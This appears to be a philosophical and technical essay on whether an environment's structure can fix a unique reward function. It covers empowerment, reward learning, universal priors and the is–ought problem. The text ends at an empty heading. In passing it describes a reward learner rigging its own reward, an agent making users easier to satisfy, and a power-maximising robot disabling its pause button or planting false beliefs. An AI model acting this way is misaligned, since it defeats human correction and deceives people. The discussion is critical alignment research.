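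Mindermann and Armstrong think the task may still be possible. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would determine the rest. One example is the assumption that Alice usually picks the better action. This is sensible for a person crossing a room with a vase in it, but much less reliable for someone choosing a pension.

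### Learning a reward without steering it

So far, the robot has studied Alice before acting. If it keeps learning its reward function while it acts, it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that a learning process should meet. This process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h.

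The process is uninfluenceable if the environment μ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions and the history only provides evidence about μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

In their example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Becoming a banker scores 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 under the doctor reward.

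| What the child believes | Expected reward function after asking | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor, whichever parent it asks | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Half banker, half doctor, whichever parent it asks | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker if it asks the mother, doctor if it asks the father | Riggable |

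If the parents agree, asking either one reveals which career is right. If their answers are independent, they may disagree, and then the child's career depends on which parent it asks. It can't predict which parent will favour banking, so it can't steer the result towards banking. In the last case it can predict this, so it asks the mother. If asking her also reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child would still ask her, because it would prefer a total of 9 as a banker to 1 as a doctor, even though asking her lowers the reward for either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of waste if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

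They propose a fix based on counterfactuals. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can't change that reward by writing in the envelope.

They tested the repair on a 4×3 grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The repaired agent treated the mother's answer as the correct reward, meaning the answer she would give if the agent went straight to her. The table gives the total reward for each agent's best policy, and the actual totals are calculated using the mother's answer.

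| Situation | Ordinary agent, by its own count | Ordinary agent, actual | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided asking either, because an answer would have ended its uncertainty and left it with the less rewarding career. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father, who stood closer.

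Even with an uninfluenceable process, the reward doesn't come from the environment alone, because someone has to supply P(R | μ), the rule that connects facts about the world to reward functions. In the grid, the experimenters decided that only the mother's answer counts, but a rule that deferred to the father would be just as uninfluenceable. Most designers would want people to be able to modify the process while the agent is running, but Armstrong and colleagues note that such a process is almost certainly riggable, and therefore influenceable. To avoid this, the designer has to get the rule right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

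### Heart rates and exam results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose replacing human judgements with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment that measure the effects of an agent's actions. Developers usually train language models on human judgements of an answer, made before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its judges underrate. With grounded rewards, a health assistant could use its owner's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can also provide grounded signals, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it, which even an expert could only guess from the recipe.

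Silver and Sutton list more than two dozen signals, including hunger, profit, carbon dioxide levels, likes, pain and energy consumption. Having so many makes it harder to find a canonical reward. If the Dock has a thermometer, the Library a microphone and the Pit a motion sensor, an agent could maximise or minimise any of the three readings. Nothing in the readings determines which one matters or whether higher is better.

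In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user makes this choice. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return Spanish exam results. The user can then report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines signals. The system therefore optimises measured signals at the lower level and the user's feedback at the top level.

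This division of labour is plausible because people are better at noticing that something has gone wrong than at writing a complete reward function, and measurements can guide the agent between their comments. For example, a drug might lower a user's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and the dissatisfied user could get the network to give heart rate less weight. Silver and Sutton expect that such corrections could stop an agent that maximises paperclips before it uses up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

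But a reward that keeps changing in response to the user is the kind of process that Armstrong and colleagues expect to be riggable. If user satisfaction is the top-level goal, the agent can pursue it by serving the user's interests or by making the user easier to satisfy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may unintentionally favour behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment.

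### Giving other people options

An assistant could help people get whatever they want without guessing what that is. Its reward would then be a person's empowerment, the measure of control described earlier for an agent's own actions. In 2020, Yilun Du and colleagues had an assistant estimate a person's empowerment from how much the final states vary when the person acts at random. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. They note that researchers had mostly tested such methods in simple grids and video games.

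The method, called Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A programmer writing routine code has little influence on the future of the program, because the next few lines are easy to predict. A language model finds the stopping point by estimating the probability of each piece of text in a program that a person has already written. The training example is the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, multiplying them in turn gives 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

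Eighteen people tried Empower and a strong baseline, and 78% preferred Empower. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no user ratings, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal. The experimenters measured preference and success at assigned tasks, and the training rule, a filter for predictable text, only approximates the mathematical definition of empowerment.

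The method counts only one programmer's options, not those of a colleague who has to maintain the code or a customer who has to use it. This hardly matters with a single user and a single file, but giving Ann the only key to the Dock takes away Ben's access. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) names this conflict in its title.

### Adding up people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an explicit rule for weighing people against each other. For each person h, the robot considers a wide set of possible goals, such as being in a certain room at a certain time. It estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve each goal g if they had it, and calculates

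X_h = Σ_g V(g)^ζ and W_h = log₂ X_h

where W_h is the person's power in bits. With ζ = 2, two outcomes that the person can bring about for certain give X = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to make the world more reliable for people. Its own reward at each moment is

U = −( Σ_h X_h^(−ξ) )^η

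with ξ = 1 and η = 1.1 in their experiment. The negative exponent makes losses count for most when a person has few options left.

Suppose Ann and Ben are both in the Hub, and each possible goal is to be in one of the four rooms two steps from now. Each person can achieve any of these goals, so both have X = 4 and the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If the robot traps Ben in the Pit, his X falls to 1 and the sum is more than 1, no matter how many rooms it builds for Ann. But when two people have the same large number of options, the robot will still take one from the first if this gives the second at least two more.

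In a grid world with one robot and one person, a locked door kept the person out of part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The test was small, and because it included only one person, it does not show how the rule for sharing power works in practice.

Heitzig and Potham also analyse simple cases mathematically. A robot that maximised plain empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, but their robot offers roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For ζ = 2 and β = 2, that is about six options. If the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot may ask for confirmation twice before it obeys.

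The robot will generally leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. If it considers itself very useful, it may disable the pause button too. It may also give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase total human power, but a person trying to pause the robot would probably object.

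The robot does not need to know anyone's actual goals, but this only partly avoids the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raised. To estimate what people can achieve, the robot still needs a model of how they plan, including their habits, their mistakes and their expectations of others. It also needs a set of possible goals, which the formula weights equally, as empowerment does with outcomes.

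Treating everyone alike is also a decision. Heitzig and Potham take this rule and the aversion to inequality from welfare economics, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise bases its objective on a fair aggregate of power across people and over time. The building's owner might object that a visitor's options shouldn't count as much as hers. Heitzig and Potham also note that in very large settings, it may be unclear how to handle population ethics and who counts as human. Their formula takes the list of people as given.

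## Whether the environment picks out one reward

Each proposal so far amounts to a rule, F, that takes a description of an environment and returns a reward function. Some descriptions include only the doors, while others also include food, heart rates or the people in the building. The environment picks out one reward only if reasonable conditions on F leave a single possible reward function, or a single family of equivalent ones.

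### Indifference to names

A mild condition is that names shouldn't matter, so relabelling the rooms and doors should relabel the rewards and change nothing else. The arguments from this condition, here and in the next two subsections, don't come from a published paper, but readers can check them against the table of doors.

Suppose that action 3 in the Library always stays put instead of depending on a coin toss. The Dock and the Library then each have one action that leads to the Hub and two that stay. If someone swaps the names of the two rooms and the numbers of the Hub doors that lead to them, the table doesn't change, so F must return the same rewards. But the swap also requires the Dock's reward to move to the Library, so the two rooms must have equal rewards. This holds whatever people keep there, even if the Dock contains a hospital's blood supply and the Library contains old newspapers.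 A longer table could mention the blood, but "blood" would be only another label until the table also described what blood does and for whom.

The argument assumes that a door's number has meaning only within its own room. If action 1 meant the same thing in every room, a rule could tell the two rooms apart, because an agent that always takes action 1 moves back and forth between the Hub and the Dock, while one that always takes action 2 ends up in the Library and stays there.

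In the original table, the coin toss makes the Library different from the Dock, and no two rooms are alike. A rule that ignores names can therefore identify the Library as "the room with the coin toss" and assign it any number, and it can do the same for the other three rooms. Every reward function on the four rooms comes from some rule of this kind, so the condition no longer rules anything out.

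### The sign

If F ignores names, so does −F, which reverses the sign of every reward. A rule that gives every room a reward of 0 also ignores names. These rules lead to very different behaviour. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment shuttles between the Hub and a side room. With the sign reversed, it jumps into the Pit, the only room where its reward is not negative. With a reward of 0 everywhere, all 81 policies are equally good.

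Adding more conditions of the same kind doesn't help. Many natural conditions are equations, such as that two similar rooms have equal rewards, or that the reward for two unconnected buildings is the sum of the rewards for each. If F satisfies these equations, so do −F and the constant 0. Choosing among these requires an inequality, or a stipulation that something has a positive value, and either one means deciding that one thing is better than another. The uniqueness proof behind the maximum occupancy principle includes such an inequality, which requires the gain from a path to fall as the path becomes more probable. Requiring the gain to rise instead would produce an agent that seeks the most predictable future available.

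*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same reversal for AIXI. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a reward maximiser into a minimiser, which the paper calls AIXI's "twin sister". The minimiser has the lowest possible universal intelligence but plans as well as AIXI. The reversed planner that makes Alice's goals ambiguous is a related case.

### Redrawing the rooms

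Two people can describe the same building differently and both be correct. Suppose the Dock has two spots, and action 2 leads to one and action 3 to the other. Someone who lists the spots as separate states gives the Dock three possible next states instead of two, which raises its empowerment from 1 to 1.585 bits, the same as the Hub's. Staying in the Dock is now optimal, with a return of 15.85 starting from the Hub at γ = 0.9. Shuttling between the Dock and the Hub is equally good.

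Actions raise the same problem. Counting the Pit's three idle actions separately gives it an action entropy of 1.585 bits, and counting them as one gives 0. This choice changed whether an agent following the maximum occupancy principle avoids the Pit.

One could require F to treat actions with identical effects as a single action. Empowerment meets this requirement, because a second button that does the same thing as the first does not let an agent bring about anything new. Action entropy does not meet it, so conditions on redescription can eliminate some rules.

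A stronger requirement would be that F give the same rewards however finely someone divides the states, provided the description is accurate. One accurate description merges all four rooms into a single state, "somewhere in the building", since every action taken there is certain to lead back to it. F must give each room the same reward under this description as under the finer one, so all four rooms must have equal rewards. Only constant rewards meet the requirement, so any rule that rewards one room more than another needs a prior decision about which differences between states count.

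### Where the agent ends

F also requires a definition of what counts as an action, which depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that processes data before the agent learns from it. The program can count as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and the optimal values of actions generally differ between the two views. Some theorems about learning algorithms rely on assumptions that hold under only one of the views.

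This affects derived rewards too. Suppose a safety filter sits between the agent's planner and the doors, and changes action 3 in the Hub to action 1. If the filter is part of the agent, the environment still has three different doors in the Hub, and the Hub's empowerment is 1.585 bits. If the filter is part of the environment, two of the three commands lead to the Dock, and the Hub's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as that of the Dock and the Library. An agent that starts in the Hub has a reason to keep returning there only in the first case, although the physical system is the same in both.

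In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues note that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. A rule that takes an environment as input therefore relies on a boundary between agent and environment that the theory doesn't define.

The time horizon is another choice. An unlimited horizon removes most of the differences that a rule could use, even though it might seem like the neutral option. If every move in a building were certain and reversible, and the agent could always stay put, a long enough horizon would give every room the same empowerment. In the four rooms, only the Pit's empowerment would still differ.

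### Comparing the answers

The table below shows what each derived reward favours in the four rooms, and how one further choice changes the result.

| Reward | What it favours | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, one step | Shuttling between the Hub and a side room | Two steps: any policy that stays out of the Pit |
| POWER, γ near 0 | Shuttling between the Hub and a side room | γ near 1: any policy that stays out of the Pit |
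| Path entropy, one step | The Hub | Two steps: the Library |
| Maximum occupancy, one action in the Pit | Moving among the other three rooms, with most time in the Library | Three actions in the Pit: frequent jumps into it |
| Surprise | Tossing the Library's coin | Predicting only whether the agent is in the Pit: nothing |
| Information gain, doors known | Nothing | Pit unknown: jumping in to find out |
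| Low surprise | Staying in the Dock, the Library or the Pit | A few random actions: staying in the Pit |
| Survival, if the Pit kills | Any of the 54 policies that avoid the Pit door | Pit harmless: nothing |
| Food or human preferences | Cannot be computed from the doors | Depends on where the food and people are |

Several rewards lead agents to stay out of the Pit, which is the best evidence for a common answer. But this overlap partly reflects selection, since people proposed most of these measures because they wanted agents to keep their options open, explore or survive. The reward for low surprise comes from an equally respectable theory and leads agents into the Pit.

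Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. The same applies to the rooms. The Hub has the most exits, the Library is the most random and the Pit is the most predictable. Belikov writes of progress towards "universal" intrinsic rewards, which apply across different environments. All the rewards computed from the doors are universal in this sense, so we can't use universality to choose between them.

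Agreeing on a narrower purpose, such as exploration, might help in choosing a reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare policies by how well the experience gained under one could replace the experience available under another. For instance, an agent that tours the other rooms before entering the Pit learns everything it would have learned by entering at once, but an agent that enters the Pit first learns nothing about the Dock. Viteri and colleagues show that, in a single simple environment, particular rewards for visit counts, prediction error, empowerment and information gain all have optimal policies that explore worse than some alternative by this standard. They also construct an objective that increases whenever exploration strictly improves. A criterion like this can therefore identify bad rewards and support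 a better one, but it applies only once someone has decided that the agent should explore.

### A partial uniqueness theorem

*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) comes closest to a positive result. It requires that a reward for curiosity depend on the agent's information about the environment but not on how the agent represents that information. Under its conditions, the reward for a state can depend only on the state's occupancy, the share of time the agent spends there under its current policy. The only remaining choice is a strictly concave function, one whose graph always bends downwards. If p(s) is the occupancy of state s, then −log₂ p(s) and 1/√p(s) both have the required form. Both give a higher reward for a room the less often the agent visits it.

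In the four rooms, even the choice of f makes no difference. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the Hub can spend exactly a quarter of its discounted time in each room, and this equal split is best for every strictly concave f. The agent achieves it by taking the Pit door on one in nine visits to the Hub, dividing the other visits equally between the Dock and the Library, and leaving a side room on one step in three.

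That is much more than the other proposals achieve, but it depends on the list of states. If the Dock's two spots are listed separately, the even split gives each of the five states a fifth of the time, so the Dock's total share rises from a quarter to two fifths. The theorem does settle the sign, since reversing the sign of a strictly concave function makes it convex. It uses an inequality that specifies how the return may change when a summary of the data discards information. It also assumes that the agent's reward should be about information.

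### Natural descriptions

A single best description of the world would solve the problem of the two spots in the Dock, but physics does not provide a usable one. The spots are a measurable distance apart, so a full physical description distinguishes them. But it also distinguishes every position of every speck of dust, so an agent that used it would almost never be in the same state twice. To get four rooms, or five, someone has to group the physical states, and physics allows many groupings.

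Physics may not determine the boundary of the agent either. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that agency is a feature of descriptions that leave out some of the physical links between events. For example, we can replace the statement "if we compress a gas, its temperature rises" with one about what happens if the gas interacts with something in a certain way, without mentioning anyone who chose to compress it. The first version includes a free choice because its description is incomplete. If this is right, a complete physical account of the building would include the agent's decisions among the events, and a rule that needs a set of available actions would have to get it from elsewhere.

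A more promising idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2021. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect far away, and a few summary quantities capture nearly everything that does. Wentworth hypothesized that many kinds of mind would therefore arrive at the same summaries. A person, a robot and an alien might all treat a tree as one object without tracking its cells. If they would also treat the Dock as one room, the Dock's empowerment is 1 bit.

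How far such convergence goes is an empirical question, and it may go far. But the hypothesis is about concepts. Even if everyone recognises a tree, that does not determine whether to plant more trees or cut them down, and the hypothesis would support −F as much as F.

### The search for a natural machine

The theory of universal intelligence has its own version of this problem, because its measure of simplicity depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Any derived reward that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses or goals therefore also depends on that machine. For the agent that jumped into the Pit to gain information, each action there was worth 2 bits because all four destinations were equally likely. If the agent's universal machine makes "stay in the Pit" simple enough to get 97% of the weight, leaving 1% for each other room, an action is worth about 0.24 bits.

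Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. He connects simplicity to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which means green until 2020 and blue afterwards. In a language with this word, "all emeralds are grue" is simpler than the equivalent statement in terms of green and blue. The simplicity of a goal also depends on the language. If "Dit" means the Dock for the first hundred steps and the Pit after that, then "stay in the Dit" is a short instruction, and "stay in the Dock" takes longer to express.

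In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find natural machines. He starts with a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine running a random program prints this string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). Another universal machine could print the string whenever its input is 0 and otherwise behave like the ordinary one. Given random input, it would print the string at least half the time. This second machine seems contrived, and Müller looked for a precise way to say why. It can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Müller imagined a random walk in which universal machines keep imitating one another. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, machines that are easy to imitate would appear often, and each machine's frequency would give it a natural weight.

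The walk never settles into stable frequencies. Müller constructs a sequence of machines, each of which mostly imitates a slightly changed copy of itself, rather like a computer virus. Starting from the first machine, the walk has at least a 28.9% chance of following the sequence forever. Some smaller collections of machines do have stable frequencies, but picking one still leaves a choice between it and its relabelled versions. Applying the same reversible relabelling to every machine's outputs gives a collection that works equally well, and Müller proves that for some relabellings it is a different collection.

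Müller interprets these relabellings as renaming the objects that the strings describe, so his result is closely related to the argument about the Dock and the Library. Complete indifference to names would require every string to have the same probability, and no probability distribution can do that for infinitely many strings. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail. His proofs cover only his own construction, and the wider conclusion is an argument by analogy, though a good one.

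In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, horizon, and sets of actions and observations. Six years later, he and Jan Leike showed that the choice of machine can matter enormously. One of their machines gives equal weight to every way of scrambling the agent's actions over its whole lifetime. The agent then expects the same rewards whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

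Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, favours a policy that the designer chooses. The machine gives a high weight to a world in which any departure from this policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, that world looks the same as the others, so the agent never learns that departing would not have this result. It keeps following the policy while its expected reward stays above a small threshold ε. For a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the maximum universal intelligence.

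Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural and hope that these failures will guide the search for better ones. One could require that a machine and some reference machine each imitate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001, so to exclude it, the requirement must limit the length of the program that the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one. Someone must also still choose the reference machine, and it is hard to derive that choice from physics. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of an observer, begins by fixing an arbitrary universal machine.

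### States that presuppose goals

Deriving goals from states is circular if states themselves come from goals. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that they do, drawing partly on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things by the purpose they serve. On this account, various objects count as cups because people can drink from them.

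Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. They put two distributions in the same state if the goal ranks them equally. In their example, six routes lead from your home to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form one state and the others form a second. Even the state of a pendulum, its angle and speed, suits physicists and engineers who want to predict and control it.

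This undermines the idea that we have a neutral list of states before we start looking for a reward. Whether the Dock is one state or two depends on whether the difference between the spots matters for some purpose. But the environment still determines which experiences are possible and how likely they are; the Pit, for example, has no exit whatever the goal.

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that they now need to explain where goals come from. Using values to choose goals would be circular if goals determine values, and appealing to higher-order preferences starts an infinite regress. They suggest choosing a goal by the quality of the states it creates, because some qualities are arguably useful whatever the goal. Their example is telic controllability, which means the agent can get from its default behaviour to any of these states through a series of limited policy changes. By this standard,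 controlling the centre is a better goal in a chess opening than checkmate, which is too far off to plan for.

This is a sensible way to match an agent's goals to its abilities, but it can't determine a unique goal. If a goal ranks two distributions equally, so does its reverse, so both goals create the same states with the same controllability. A goal that ranks everything equally creates a single state, which any agent can reach. Amir and colleagues balance controllability against the fineness of the states, which counts against this empty goal. But someone still has to choose the balance, the default behaviour and the size of the permitted changes.

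### Agency and frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the problem from what an agent's goal is to whether something is an agent at all. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

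They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables an observer includes in a causal model. Their example for the goal is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, which one could describe as its goal. As with Alice, behaviour alone doesn't settle which goal a system has, so an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Finally, a policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself has to change.

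Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on a frame. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists can convert exactly between frames, and observers in every frame agree on whether two trains collide. Some frames may also be better than others. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one could prefer the frame that best predicts and explains what a system does, which Abel and colleagues mention as a direction for research. A thermostat's set point might pass this test, but a rock's supposed goal of rolling downhill would fail because it adds nothing to the physical explanation.

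Living things may have a boundary that no observer has to choose. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define autonomy as a system's ability to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is while matter flows in and out. A cell that keeps rebuilding its membrane is a simple example. They define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's continued viability, which would give a cell a direction as well as a boundary.

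The agent in the four rooms rebuilds nothing, so this account gives it neither. For organisms, the account gives a more definite answer than the doors could, but still a broad one, because many ways of life keep an organism viable. The answer may also change over time. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve the term "open-endedness" for systems that reconstruct the norms that define their future viability, and such a system's goal could change even if its surroundings stayed the same.

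## Whether a derived reward still contains normative choices

If keeping itself viable counts as a goal, a bacterium has a more definite goal than the agent in the four rooms. A doctor can accept this and still prescribe an antibiotic to kill the bacterium. Even if an organism's situation gives it a goal, that doesn't settle whether the organism ought to pursue that goal, or whether anyone else ought to help the organism or build something like it. The same questions would arise for an artificial agent if, contrary to the results so far, some set of conditions left exactly one reward function for every environment.

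### The missing premise

The objection to treating such a reward as the right one has three premises:

1. The rule that derives the reward uses only facts such as where the doors lead, where the food is or how people behave.
2. Anyone who deliberately gives an agent this reward as its goal has decided that what it rewards is worth pursuing.
3. Facts of the kind in the first premise do not settle that decision.

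If all three are true, using a derived reward involves a normative choice, however good the derivation is.

The third premise goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. A uniqueness theorem would not justify this step by itself. Even if control is the only reward that meets these five conditions, the conclusion that the agent ought to seek control needs a further premise, that the agent ought to seek whatever meets them. A better proof of the theorem would not provide that premise.

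Hume's point has exceptions if it is read as a claim about logic alone. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior noted that any statement implies a longer one that adds an alternative. For example, "the Pit has no exit" implies "either the Pit has no exit or the agent ought to jump in". If the longer statement counts as an "ought", an "ought" can follow from an "is". But an agent that already knows the Pit has no exit learns nothing from the longer statement about whether to jump. The objection requires only that facts about the building do not, by themselves, favour one course of action over another.

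G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903), supports the same premise. Moore observed that for any natural property someone offers as the definition of "good", such as being pleasant, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Someone who understands the formula for empowerment and has calculated that the Hub has 1.585 bits of it can still ask whether it is good to be in the Hub, so "good" doesn't mean "high in empowerment".

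This argument is about meanings, so it doesn't rule out discovering that goodness is empowerment, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was. But chemists had samples of water to analyse. A researcher studying goodness would have to start with things that people already judge to be good and check whether empowerment explains those judgements, so the research would depend on value judgements from the beginning.

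### A unique reward that ignores pain

Suppose a theorem showed that one-step empowerment is the only acceptable reward. The agent would then shuttle between the Hub and a side room. Suppose also that the Hub's floor is wired to give a caged dog an electric shock whenever the agent arrives. The shocks don't change where any door leads, so the agent's reward stays the same, and the agent hurts the dog every second step for as long as it runs. This reward is a terrible goal to give an agent, even though it isn't arbitrary, since no designer picked it and no alternative meets the conditions.

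Adding the dog's pain to the description of the environment would let the rule respond to it, but the rule might reward the pain instead of penalizing it. The maximum occupancy principle with a positive β, for instance, would reward unpredictable howling because it adds variety. For the rule to penalize pain, someone has to decide that pain is bad. Nearly everyone would agree, but that is still a normative choice.

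Conversely, an arbitrary goal can be acceptable. If the owner wants both the Dock and the Library cleaned and tosses a coin to decide which comes first, the robot's first task is arbitrary, and nothing is wrong with it. Proving that a reward is not arbitrary rebuts the objection that the designer could just as well have chosen another, but the reward could still be bad.

### Moral facts that motivate

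Moral realists can reject the third premise. They hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Most also accept that two worlds alike in every other way, including the dog's nervous system, must be alike in what is good and bad. If they are right, there is a correct rule that takes a complete description of a world and returns what is worth pursuing in it. The third premise would then hold only for thin descriptions such as the table of doors.

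This reply establishes only that a correct rule exists. Many rules turn descriptions into numbers, and a designer would need moral knowledge to recognise the correct one, which the transition probabilities don't provide.

Some realists also believe that moral facts motivate anyone who really grasps them, so a person who really grasps that shocking the dog is wrong has some motivation to stop. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that facts with this power would be too unlike anything else in the universe to be credible. If he was wrong, a sufficiently capable agent might discover the moral facts and act on them whatever its designers rewarded. It is hard to see how this would work for an agent like AIXI, which could learn that people call the shocks wrong, use this to predict what they will do, and continue to maximise its rewards.

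In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. He leaves moral realism aside because observation can't currently settle it, and hopes instead to learn which kinds of system respond to moral considerations. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. If the smart bomb exploded anyway, that would be evidence against the claim that moral facts motivate every intelligent system, but not against moral realism itself.

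### Aims that come with being an agent

Constitutivists try to derive norms from what it takes to act. Someone who moves chess pieces without aiming at checkmate isn't playing chess. If acting also requires a particular aim, every agent has that aim and no designer has to choose it.

Christine Korsgaard and J. David Velleman developed the best-known versions. Korsgaard compares agents with houses. A house that lets in the rain is bad by the standard of what a house is, and an agent too divided for its movements to count as its own is bad in the same way. She argues that agents can unify themselves only by acting on principles they could will as universal laws, and that morality is therefore part of agency. Velleman proposes that action aims at making sense to oneself, and thinks this aim favours morality without guaranteeing it.

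Velleman's aim can be roughly tested in the four rooms. An agent that knows which of the 81 policies it follows can predict its own choices perfectly. A Pit-seeker that expects to enter the Pit, and does so, makes as much sense to itself as a Dock-seeker does. The aim constrains people more because they have characters, histories and relationships to make sense of, but the extra constraint comes from those details of their lives. Korsgaard's version would exclude more goals if it worked, but a single-minded Pit-seeker seems about as unified as an agent can be.

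Armstrong mentions a related argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth reasons that agents need both to achieve any purpose, so each must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires each to grant the same right to others. Critics usually attack the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A Dock-seeker needs the key if the Dock is locked, but it can try to get the key without believing that anyone has a duty to let it.

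David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose a constitutivist proves that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. Someone who lacks it can reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but without the aim. They would need a reason to be an agent, and the definition of agency doesn't provide one.

Velleman and Luca Ferrero answer that nobody can make this choice. A chess player can leave the table, but anyone who asks Enoch's question and weighs the answer is already exercising agency. Enoch replies that an aim can be inescapable without giving anyone a reason to pursue it. For example, a prisoner forced to play chess forever might still see no reason to win.

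That dispute is about people, and designers of machines can avoid much of it. Even if designers can't escape the aims of agency, they can build a shmagent. A machine without Velleman's aim might not act in his sense, but it could still open the door to the Pit and go in. Constitutivism might show that designers are committed to certain values and ought to build machines that respect them, but the designers would still have to put those values into the reward.

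### Intelligence as its own end

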